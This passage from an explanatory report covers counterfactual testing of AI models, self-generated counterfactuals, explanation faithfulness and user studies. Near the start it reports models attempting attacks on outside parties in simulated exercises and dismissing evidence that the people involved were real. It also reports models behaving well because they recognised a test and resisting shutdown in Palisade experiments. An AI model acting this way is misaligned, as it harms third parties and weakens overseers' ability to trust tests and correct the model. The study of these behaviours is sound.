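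- **The edits may have come too late.** The summary was from a point at which the model had already chosen its plan. The same facts might have mattered more at the start.

Järviniemi and colleagues favour motivated reasoning as an explanation, which overlaps with some of these. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would also let the model continue. If this explanation is right, adding more facts may do little, because the model will find reasons to dismiss them. The researchers describe their evidence about the underlying cause as indirect, partly because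 they didn't have details of how Anthropic trained the model.

Another difficulty is that the replays used simulated tools, so a model that concluded its surroundings were fake would have been correct. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays for this reason, but they think the problem was small for Mythos 5.

They also built 100 different simulated exercises and ran eight models on them to check whether the fault appeared on new inputs. Mythos 5 attempted an attack on an outside party in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra and 8% or less for each of the other six. Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in between 0% and 1% of runs.

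The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they would behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it has recognised the test may not behave well elsewhere, so Järviniemi and colleagues aren't confident that the lower rates, which look like a successful fix, come from better alignment. The final step of the loop only works if the model treats the new inputs as it would treat real ones.

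### Faults that nobody thought to vary

The loop works best when a fault occurs often and depends on something a person can name and edit, and when the right output is clear. The film ratings and the wording of a shutdown instruction both meet these conditions.

Editing inputs can't find a fault that depends on something every test held fixed. Palisade moved the instruction and discovered that its placement mattered. If every test had put it in the user's message, the results for o3 and GPT-5 would have suggested that a polite request was enough. All of these experiments also used the same basic task, a few maths problems with a warning in the middle. As Thorstad points out, no significant harm would have followed if a model had resisted. The experiments can't show how the models would respond to a shutdown request during a different task with more at stake.

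Automatic search helps because it can test edits that a person would overlook, such as changes to film ratings. But it can only try the edits its designers allow. MiCE rewrites words inside a review, so it can't reveal that a classifier behaves differently when given several reviews together.

Faults with rare triggers are even harder to find. If a fault is caused by a particular phrase that appears in one input out of 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of containing it. A search for small edits is also unlikely to produce the phrase unless part of it is enough to start shifting the model's output.

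Some faults are never investigated because nobody recognises the outputs as failures. For example, if a model slightly underrates one group of job applicants, each score still looks reasonable. So it's worth testing edited versions of some inputs that the model seems to have handled correctly. It also helps to record what stayed the same in every test, such as the task, the language, the length of the conversation and the position of the instructions, and to have someone who didn't design the tests choose what to vary next.

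## Asking a language model what would have changed its answer

A user can also find something worth varying by asking the model itself. If a language model rates a patient as high risk, the user can ask what would have had to be different for it to answer "low risk", and the reply is usually specific and sensible. This reply is a self-generated counterfactual, meaning a counterfactual explanation that a model writes for its own output. The clinical test in the previous section relied on such edits, and only a quarter of them were valid.

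Testing one takes three steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. The user asks the model to edit the input so that it would have given a different answer.
3. The user gives the edited input to the same model in a new conversation and checks the answer.

The edited input is tested in a new conversation because a model that still has its first answer and the edit in its context may just stay consistent with them. Suppose a model predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135, then states that it would have predicted low risk at 110. If it still predicts high risk in a new conversation, given the same details but a pressure of 110, its statement was false, even if a doctor would find it reasonable.

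### Edits that overshoot or fall short

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, wanted to measure minimality as well as validity. That requires knowing the nearest input that flips the answer, which nobody can find by listing every possible text. They therefore built three small datasets that contain every combination of a few features, and turned each row into a short description:

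- **Income:** does a person of a given age and education earn more than $50,000? (1,920 rows)
- **House prices:** does a house with a given area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors cost more than $1.5 million? (1,600 rows)
- **Heart disease:** does a patient of a given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol level have the disease? (1,936 rows)

Seven models answered every row: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. This showed exactly where each model's answers switched. Each model then wrote an edit for every row. In one condition, the edit only had to flip the answer. In the other, it had to be the smallest edit that would do so, and the prompt included an explanation of how distance worked.

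An edit was valid if the model gave the other answer when it saw the edited row afresh. The distance was Gower's distance, which for numerical features divides each change by the feature's full range and averages the results. Excess distance is how much further the edit went than it needed to:

excess distance = *d*(original, edit) − *d*(original, nearest row that flips the answer)

Suppose a house has 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and one floor, and the nearest house that changes the model's answer differs only in having 4,000 square feet. Area in this dataset ranges from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so the distance between the two houses is (1,000/9,500)/4, or about 0.03. If the model instead suggests the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is about 0.73 and the excess over the nearest house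 is 0.70. This edit is valid, but the user learns almost nothing from it about where the model's decision boundary lies.

Real edits were often like this. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it suggested the largest possible house 46% of the time. Here are its overall results:

| o3 | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess distance, any edit allowed | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
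| Excess distance, smallest edit requested | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Found a nearest flip, any edit allowed | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Found a nearest flip, smallest edit requested | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

Excess distance is averaged over valid edits only, so the great improvement in the second row leaves out invalid edits. All of o3's edits were valid when any edit was allowed, but only around 40% were when the prompt asked for the smallest. Across the seven models, average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. The models went from changing far too much to changing too little. No model found a nearest flip more than 32% of the time on any dataset.

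The wording of the request doesn't seem to cause the trade-off. Llama 3.3 70B showed the same trade-off on house prices with all 20 rewordings and all three other distance measures.

### Why the edits miss

Mayne and colleagues checked three possible reasons. One was that the model's answers might be too unstable for any edit to be reliably right. To test this, they reworded the income question in 50 ways and had Llama 3.3 70B answer each version with random sampling. Its answers were stable except in a narrow band near the boundary, and 91.4% of its invalid edits stayed invalid under all 50 wordings.

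Errors in calculating distance could also explain some of the weaker models' failures, but not o3's. When the models had to pick the closest of four houses, those that reason before answering were right 98% to 100% of the time, with o3 at 100%. The others were right 58% to 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The remaining possibility is that the models don't predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of written reasoning from the larger DeepSeek-R1 model. In these samples, the model compared candidate edits correctly by distance, but the reasoning never explicitly addressed whether an edit would change the model's own answer, and it often described the decision as if another model were making it. Instructing the model to predict its answer to each candidate raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the valid edits overshot slightly more.

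This third explanation seems the most likely, although 30 samples from one model can't establish it for all seven. It also fits how developers train models. Training on text prediction rewards a model for knowledge of the world, but the usual later training doesn't reward it for predicting what it would output in another conversation.

### Do larger models do better?

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They tested ten open models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with 1 billion to just over 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and on pairs of sentences where one may or may not follow from the other. With each doubling in model size, the share of edits that flipped the model's answer rose by about 12 percentage points. This trend can only hold over a limited range, since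 going from 1 to 70 billion parameters already implies a rise of about 74 points out of a possible 100.

They also compared three prompts. The rationale-guided prompt had the model name the key evidence for its answer and then change that evidence. It produced smaller edits, and more of them fell on words that human annotators had marked as relevant, but these edits changed the model's answer less often. Edits that look more like human explanations can therefore be less reliable at showing what would change the model's answer. The most effective prompt overall, which kept the original answer and the request for an edit in one conversation, was best in 12 of 20 model-task combinations.

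Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and the quality of its edits. The two studies measured different things, however:

| | Mayne and colleagues | Kalyvas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Two to four features, described in words | Film reviews and sentence pairs |
| Request | Any edit, or the smallest edit | Always a minimal edit |
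| Size of edit | Distance beyond the nearest flip | Similarity to the original text |
| Models | Seven, with at least 27 billion parameters where the size is public | Ten, from 1 billion to over 70 billion |

Kalyvas and colleagues use "faithfulness" for what this report calls validity, so both studies measured whether the answer flipped. But similarity to the original doesn't show whether the model changed more than it needed to. If a model changes ten words of a 500-word review when one would have been enough, 98% of the words are still the same.

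More importantly, the two tasks require different abilities. An edit that turns a hostile review into a friendly one changes the correct label, so any competent classifier will change its answer too. The model only needs to be good at editing and classifying reviews, so a 70-billion-parameter model unsurprisingly beats a 1-billion-parameter one. In the income task, a model can't use general knowledge to work out the exact age at which its own answer switches.

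The two results are therefore compatible, and neither shows that larger models are better at predicting *themselves*. Reviews that the model misclassifies would be a better test, because changing their real sentiment would not reliably change the model's answer.

### Using an explanation to predict other answers

An explanation may be useful even if it doesn't contain a precise edit. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2024) proposes judging an explanation by whether it lets people predict the model's answers to related questions, a property it calls counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly "because all birds can fly", a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If the model instead says that penguins can't fly, its explanation was misleading.

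*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. It used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on topics such as diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. In most datasets, the two cases in a pair were real entries that differed in at most two features. Five other language models received the first case and the tested model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to the second case, once with its explanation and once without.

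The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 75% to 82%, the explanation provides 7 of the 25 points available, or 28%. The 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%, a gain of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points in accuracy. The score rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the commercial models.

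For the models examined, between about 6% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women were swapped.

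Most of the benefit also doesn't depend on the model explaining itself. The average score was 28.0% to 33.2% when the explanation came from a model in another family that had given the same answer, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% for self-explanations. The other model's explanation provided around nine-tenths of the benefit, presumably because it set out sensible criteria for the task that the first model was already likely to follow. Self-explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so they do seem to contain a little extra information.

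Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with people. Their 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to variations on yes/no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The accuracy figures come from 700 questions per condition. If we treat the conditions as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points, so the improvement in accuracy could easily be chance.

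How much the explanations helped also depended on who was predicting and how the researchers varied the questions. A weaker language model gained about 30 points on average from the explanations, and a stronger one gained about 15, since it was better at predicting without them. The volunteers gained 6 points on questions with extra background facts but lost 2 on variations written by GPT-3.5. A single figure for how much explanations help is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the test questions.

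### Planting a cause in the question

If adding a hint to a question changes a model's answer, the researcher knows at least one cause of the answer and can check whether the model's explanation mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied this test to models that write out their reasoning before answering. According to *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), the models acknowledged using the hints in only a minority of cases.

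Eftekharizadeh ran a version in which models explained their answers after giving them. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions included a one-sentence hint that a domain expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. With the hint, the three main models, all small, chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh then asked the model, in a separate request, why it had chosen that option. Three of the four models tested attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of their explanations, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

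These explanations left out the hint, so they were incomplete accounts of what changed the answer. But we can't tell from this omission whether the hint had no influence on the explanation or shaped it without being mentioned. Looking inside the model can be misleading too, because its internal activity can contain information that the model doesn't use.

Eftekharizadeh therefore proposes deciding in advance what would count against a claim that the explanation draws on the hint. Each measured effect needs a control that goes through the same procedure but contains no information about which option the hint named. The control must produce less than half the effect, even after allowing for statistical uncertainty.

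In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, a pattern of internal activity indicated very accurately which option the hint had named. Erasing this pattern shifted the model's probabilities for the first word of the explanation, but only about 0.3% as much as changing the hint itself. Erasing a random pattern with similar statistical properties had a smaller effect. But erasing a pattern fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so the claim failed.

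None of the three main models passed. The fourth passed on one of the two interventions, but the real edit there was about three to twelve times the size of the control edits, which could account for the difference. Eftekharizadeh labels a failure "not established" rather than concluding that the explanation doesn't depend on the hint, because the information could reach the explanation by a route the test didn't cover. The standard is demanding but reasonable for anyone who claims that a self-explanation describes the process behind an answer.

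### Training models to mention what mattered

Since ordinary training doesn't reward accurate self-explanations, some researchers have tried rewarding them directly. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) added a single word or a biased hint to questions and recorded whether the model's answer changed. For example, adding "secretly" to "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report" might change the model's account of Jordan's motive from being helpful to taking credit. They rewarded the model's explanation for mentioning the addition if the answer had changed, or for leaving it out if the answer hadn't.

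The score for a whole dataset was the correlation between whether an addition changed the model's answer and whether it appeared in the explanation. If an addition changes the answer in 50 of 100 cases, and appears in the explanation in 40 of those 50 and 10 of the other 50, the correlation is 0.6. A model that always mentioned the addition, or never did, would score zero.

When the addition was a single word, this training raised the score from near zero to 0.536 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. Training the models only to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the addition had changed their answer worked about as well on that question (0.537 and 0.552). But those models still usually left the addition out of their explanations, and sometimes wrote that it had no effect.

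With biased hints, the reported scores after training were 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. The paper gives the same two figures for both kinds of training, which may be a copying error, so the results for single words are safer to rely on. Cheah and colleagues also note that they recorded only once, before training, which additions changed the answer. A trained model might answer differently, and some of the improvement could come from its answers moving closer to the old records.

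Training on one kind of addition transferred poorly to the other. The best result was 0.178, for Llama trained on single words and tested on hints. A method by Hase and Potts, described in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), has a similar problem. It gained 35 percentage points in tests with planted hints, but only 2 on more general benchmark questions. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) reports that different measures of faithfulness can disagree substantially, so one good score is weak evidence that explanations have become more faithful in general.

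Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained models on a much wider range of causes. They had an AI agent look for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations, then edit and rerun the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 runs. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 runs.

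Models trained to predict whether such edits would change their behaviour also got better at predicting the effect of planted hints, which they hadn't seen in training. Training them to write full explanations worked less well. It raised the larger model's accuracy at recognising the influence of hints from 59% to 68% but didn't help the smaller model. On other behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

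### Does a model have special access to itself?

A model trained to predict its own behaviour may have learned general facts about itself that any other model could learn from the same data. To test this, researchers train a second model on the first one's behaviour and compare their predictions. Karvonen and colleagues ran this test in both directions with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the researchers found no evidence that either model had special access to its own behaviour.

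*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite. It describes a version of Qwen3.6-27B with an added "observer" role, which shares the model's internal numbers and answers questions about what the model did. On tests for behaviour such as flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks, the observer scored 0.907. A score of 1 means it always rated bad behaviour as more likely in cases where it occurred than in cases where it didn't, and 0.5 is chance. The untrained model scored 0.776 when asked the questions as ordinary follow-ups. Two larger models trained on the same data as the observer scored 0.684 and 0.647.

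That gap probably overstates the advantage of special access, because a more capable outside model with no such training scored 0.828 just by reading the transcripts. The training seems to have been a poor fit for the two outside models. Still, the observer beat every alternative on average. Detecting that a model lied is a different task from predicting which edit would change its answer, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. It is still an open question whether models have useful special access to the causes of their answers.

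### Treating the reply as a hypothesis

It is safest to treat a self-generated counterfactual as a suggestion for an experiment. Suppose the model that sorts complaint emails generates the reply that it would have escalated one if the legal threat had been in the first paragraph. The developer can test this with repeated runs and a control edit, as in the earlier email example. If the escalation rate rises clearly, the evidence for the counterfactual is as good as if a person had thought of the edit. The test still gives evidence only about inputs and outputs, so it doesn't show that the reply described the process that produced the original answer.

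If the edit doesn't change the answer, the model's claim was wrong, but the feature it named may still matter. Mayne and colleagues found that models tend to overshoot when free to change anything and to fall short when asked for the smallest change, so it may help to ask for both edits. Suppose a model rates a house of 3,000 square feet as worth less than $1.5 million. Asked what area would change its answer, it suggests 10,000, and asked for the smallest such area, it suggests 3,500. If the first edit flips the answer and the second doesn't, the answer switches somewhere between 3,500 and 10,000 square feet. Provided it switches only once as area increases, repeatedly testing the midpoint will locate the switch to within 500 square feet in at most four more runs.

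If nobody can rerun the model, perhaps because the company has replaced it, the reply remains an untested hypothesis, and a lender shouldn't present it to an applicant as the reason for a refusal.

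## What people conclude from these explanations

A true counterfactual can still leave its reader with a false belief. Most papers that propose a new method don't check for this. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, only 21% of which included any test on users.

The researchers who do run such tests measure different things, and an explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. Here are four of them, with questions one could put to the refused loan applicant:

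| Measure | Example question |
|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | How helpful was this explanation? |
| Predicting the model | Would the model approve someone with an income of 46, savings of 7 and one missed payment? |
| Deciding well | Would you apply again now, or wait? |
| True beliefs about the world | Would borrowing £5,000 to raise your savings make you more likely to repay the loan? |

The answer to the second question is yes, because the score is exactly 4. The answer to the last question is no, although the borrowed money would also get the application approved.

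### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Warren and colleagues tested 127 people on an imaginary app that predicted whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used units drunk, drinking time, weight, gender and whether the person had eaten. Participants guessed the app's answer for 40 cases and saw the correct answer after each one. One group also read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. A second group read a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group read only that John was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

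Over both rounds, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant, and it amounted to fewer than two extra correct answers in 40. The paper reports an effect size of 0.22 standard deviations (*d* = 0.22), but its means and standard deviations imply nearly 0.6.

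The ratings differed much more. People who read counterfactuals were more satisfied than people who read causal explanations (*d* = 0.76) and trusted the app more (*d* = 0.88), although they were not significantly better at predicting its output. But they weren't significantly more satisfied or trusting than the control group. Much of the gap seems to come from people disliking the causal explanations, perhaps because these only repeated a number already on the screen.

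Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, found a similar gap when 177 people rated each explanation as they read it. Participants rated counterfactuals as more helpful (partial η² = 0.11, a moderate effect), but their predictions were equally accurate with either kind of explanation. Half of the participants used the alcohol app, and the others used a chemical safety app with the same numbers under unfamiliar labels, such as "PNEC rating" for whether the person had eaten. Accuracy was 66% for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, so familiarity with the subject made more difference than the kind of explanation.

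Warren and colleagues also found that some features were easier to learn about than others. Between the two rounds, accuracy improved on questions about gender (*d* = 0.50) and eating (*d* = 0.39), which each had two possible values, but not on questions about units, weight or drinking time. This pattern didn't depend on which explanation people had read, so it seems to come from practice with the cases. The number of values may matter more than whether a feature is a category or a quantity, since the cases included 60 different drinking times and 36 different weights.

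Warren and colleagues suggest that people may find "change your credit score from bad to good" easier to understand than "raise it from 3.4 to 4.6". The experiment didn't test this rewording, which also leaves out how much the score must rise.

### Making one's own decisions

Outside experiments, people more often make decisions than predict an app's output. In Celar and Byrne's second experiment, 173 people imagined that the details in each new case were their own and chose whether they would be willing to drive or to handle the chemical. This time, people who had read counterfactuals agreed with the app more often than people who had read causal explanations (partial η² = 0.03, a small effect).

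That average combines two opposite results. When the correct answer was "under the limit" or "safe", the counterfactual group did better, by 7 to 24 percentage points. When it was "over the limit" or "unsafe", the causal group did better, by 1 to 15 points. Celar and Byrne suggest that explanations help most when they mention the bad outcome. A counterfactual does this after a good result ("he would have been over the limit if…"), and a causal explanation does it after a bad one.

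A simpler possibility is that reading counterfactuals just made people more willing to say yes. Every participant had read explanations of both good and bad outcomes, and they had no explanations for the cases they had to decide. Being more willing to say yes would make them right more often when it was safe to go ahead and wrong more often when it wasn't, which is what happened. Whatever the reason, the counterfactual group was more often willing to take a risk that the app would have warned against, so it is hard to say they made better decisions, even though their average accuracy was higher.

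In the last two experiments, with 370 people, Celar and Byrne reversed all of the app's answers and explanations. Participants agreed with the faulty alcohol app only 42% to 43% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing, because they relied on what they already knew about drinking. With chemicals, they agreed 52% to 53% of the time. They also rated the faulty explanations as less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, and no longer significantly preferred counterfactuals. An applicant who knows little about credit scoring is probably closer to the people judging chemicals, and so may not notice a bad explanation. (Celar and Byrne's abstract gives a total of 731 participants for the four experiments, but the samples add up to 720.)

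### What would have been better, or worse

*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, 2022) introduces an online game for studying how people learn from counterfactuals. Players choose plants to feed a pack of aliens, and a machine learning model determines whether the pack grows or shrinks. The players have to work out a good diet. In the first study, players who received counterfactuals did better than players who received no explanation, and rated the game as more usable.

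A second study, *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), found that beginners in a game about feeding aliens learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from ones chosen to be plausible. This may not carry over to loans, because players have no prior beliefs about what aliens eat and so can't recognise an implausible diet.

In *For Better or Worse* (2023), Kuhl, André Artelt and Barbara Hammer divided 161 players into four groups. At regular intervals, the game showed one group which plants would have given a better result, and another which would have given a worse one. A third group received both kinds of counterfactual, and a fourth received neither. Players shown only the better choices eventually produced the most aliens, and those shown both kinds came second.

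Some of this advantage could come from copying, since players can use the better diet that the counterfactual describes. But Kuhl says in an AIhub interview, *Counterfactuals in explainable AI* (2023), that these players were also better than the "worse" group at identifying which plants mattered, so they had learned something about the model. Kuhl suggests that the feedback worked well because it matched the players' goal of growing the pack. If so, a counterfactual about a worse result might be more useful to someone trying to avoid a loss, such as a borrower who wants to keep a good credit rating.

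The four groups gave the game's feedback similar ratings for usefulness and usability, even though one group received no explanations. People in this study learned more without noticing any benefit, whereas people in Warren and colleagues' experiment preferred one kind of explanation without learning significantly more from it. Satisfaction ratings are therefore a poor substitute for a test of understanding.

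### Mistaking the model for the world

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people treat a fact about a model as a fact about the world. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. A control group of 30 heard nothing about AI. A second group of 31 read that an AI system had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The remaining 32 read the same prediction and a counterfactual for each of nine features, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had rented a penthouse.

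Some of the features, such as education, plausibly affect pay. Others, such as owning an office plant, seem irrelevant, and a few, such as renting a penthouse, are more likely to result from a high salary. For each feature, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with it to earn more, which measures how well they think the feature predicts pay. They also rated how strongly they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary, which is meant to measure whether they think it causes higher pay.

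| Comparison | Expected link with pay | Recommendation to Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only, against control | Higher (*p* = 0.03) | No clear difference (*p* = 0.74) |
| Prediction and counterfactuals, against prediction only | No clear difference (*p* = 0.36) | Higher (*p* < 0.001) |

The counterfactuals made people more willing to recommend acting on the features, but didn't clearly change how well people thought the features predicted pay. Because these expectations hardly changed, the stronger recommendations can't have come from a new belief that office plants and high salaries go together, which might have made it reasonable to take plants a little more seriously as a cause.

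The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation (η² = 0.03), and Tešić and Hahn describe the experiment as underpowered. Recommendations didn't rise significantly for education or working in a particular sector, which people already rated highly. Recommendations are also an imperfect measure of causal belief, since some participants may have assumed the experimenters wanted them to use the system's explanations.

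The second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the first, but half of each group also saw a warning. For people who read counterfactuals, the warning said that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with salary may not cause it, and that the explanations also described these correlations. It appeared on a separate page at the start and again before the questions.

Counterfactuals again led to stronger recommendations when there was no warning. Adding the warning lowered recommendations (*p* = 0.01, with no effect size given) to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction. It didn't significantly change any other rating. In the comparisons in Tešić and Hahn's appendix, however, people who received both the counterfactuals and the warning still gave stronger recommendations than people who had heard nothing about AI. The warning seems to have removed the extra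 effect of the counterfactuals but not the effect of mentioning an AI system.

Every counterfactual in these experiments described what the system *would have predicted*, which is a claim about the model. Participants still seem to have drawn conclusions about the world, so accurate wording isn't enough by itself to prevent that inference.

### Anticipating the user's answer

A contrastive explanation needs a foil, and the best foil for a user is often the answer they would have given. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues trained a simple model to predict that answer. The task was to choose the best of seven types of exercise for an imaginary person, such as Natalie, who is 62, wants stronger muscles and more flexibility, and enjoys indoor group activities.

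The AI recommended pilates. In one condition, it listed everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity and the fact that people usually do it in groups. In another, it said that many people would choose resistance training, which may be better for building muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. The second explanation leaves out what the two exercises have in common.

The 628 participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with their assigned kind of help, then five more alone. The table shows how many of the last five they got right, adjusted for their scores on the first five.

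| Help during the middle questions | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| AI answer with a list of reasons | 39% |
| AI answer contrasted with a random exercise | 41% |
| AI answer contrasted with the user's own answer | 43% |
| AI answer contrasted with a predicted answer | 47% |

The predicted foil led to significantly more learning than the list of reasons (*d* = 0.35), although the difference of 8 percentage points is less than half a question out of five. Its advantage over a random foil was less certain (*p* = 0.09). The comparison with no help is less reliable than the others because Buçinca and colleagues removed people who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but describe doing this only for the groups with AI help, which would make those groups look better.

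While people had help, the predicted foil didn't make them less accurate than a list of reasons did (56% against 58%), but it didn't make them more sceptical. The AI was wrong in about 29% of cases, and participants with either kind of explanation followed its wrong suggestions 58% of the time. In those cases, the foil was also wrong, so the explanation persuasively compared two wrong answers. Buçinca and colleagues suggest showing such explanations when the AI is confident.

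Using the user's own answer as the foil produced no more learning than using the predicted one, and people who had to answer first and then read why the AI's choice was better felt less competent and less in control. The predicted foil also helped some people more than others. People who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking got 52% of the final questions right, compared with 42% for those who scored low.

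### Letting users control the search

Another way to suit an explanation to its readers is to let them choose which features may change. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, tested this at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology with 64 students of technical or engineering subjects. The students spent half an hour working out which of five unnamed features affected a classifier's output. All of them could use a modified version of DiCE, which searches for several counterfactuals at once, to generate as many sets of ten as they liked.

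In a study by Kölmel and colleagues, one group used fixed settings, a second used settings that the software chose at random each time, and a third had sliders to make each feature more or less likely to change, or to exclude it. Earlier studies often gave users of interactive tools more information as well as more control, so the researchers tried to keep the available information equal across the groups.

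| Average result | Fixed | Random | User control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of exploration | 62.6 | 98.6 | 124.1 |
| Test of understanding (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but they didn't understand the classifier any better and were more frustrated. With only about 21 students per group, the study could have missed a small benefit. Treating the scores as two separate samples gives a 95% interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.6 points better with sliders than with fixed settings.

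Students with fixed settings felt they understood the most, though their test scores were about the same as other students'. Kölmel and colleagues relate this to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. The sliders may have made students more aware of what they didn't know. That would be an advantage in practice, but it would look like a failure in a satisfaction survey.

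### Writing and testing an explanation

These results suggest telling the refused loan applicant something like: "With no missed payment on file and everything else the same, our model would have approved you. This describes how the model scores applications. Changing an entry on the form may not change your ability to repay." The last two sentences serve the same purpose as Tešić and Hahn's warning, but they don't call the explanation a correlation, because the entry does affect the model's output. Nobody has tested this wording, so a lender should check that it works.

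The message should also name a specific change and leave out features that don't affect the comparison. If there is room, a second counterfactual may help. Kölmel and colleagues cite a loan experiment by Bove and colleagues in which people understood more and were more satisfied when they explored several counterfactuals instead of one.

Choosing a foil is easy for a loan decision because there are only two outcomes. When there are many, a designer can collect people's unaided answers and use the most common one that differs from the model's. It is better to show this foil before users commit to an answer, unless the aim is to find out what they think.

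Testing comprehension takes more than asking whether the explanation was clear:

- Give people new cases with the explanation hidden, and ask what the model would do.
- Include a control group that saw the decisions but no explanations.
- Include cases where the model is wrong, and record how often people follow it.
- Ask separately what would change the model's output and what would change the real outcome.
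- Compare people's confidence with their accuracy.

The loan to boost savings is a useful test of the fourth point. Someone who says this loan would lead to approval but wouldn't make repayment more likely has understood both claims.

### Do the results apply to developers?

Most of these participants were members of the public with no stake in the result, who spent less than half an hour on a model with a few features. A developer investigating a fault has more time, chooses which inputs to edit and can run the model instead of guessing its output, so small differences in how well people predict a model from memory matter less for developers. Developers should also be less likely to mistake a feature that changes the prediction for a cause of the real outcome, for example by thinking that renting a penthouse raises a person's salary. But this mistake is harder to notice when the feature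 is a plausible cause, such as a symptom in a medical model.

The Karlsruhe students are the most like developers, since nearly half studied computer science. But 61 of the 64 had little or no knowledge of explainable AI, and three of the classifier's five inputs determined its output by simple addition and subtraction. Sliders might be more useful to someone who already has a hypothesis to test. Buçinca and colleagues note that experts often rely on AI advice much as other people do, but say it is unknown whether experts also learn from it in the same way.

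A better experiment would plant a known fault in a realistic model, give counterfactuals to only some of the developers, and measure how many in each group find the cause and fix it without breaking anything else. The CheckList study described earlier came close by counting the bugs people found, but it was small and tested a way of writing edits, not counterfactual explanations.

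## Why input-output tests do not reveal the mechanism

Someone who reads every counterfactual correctly can still miss a cause. Suppose another lender refuses anyone who has missed a payment or has lived at their address for less than a year. An applicant with both problems wants to know why they were refused.

| Missed payment | Under a year at address | Decision |
|---|---|---|
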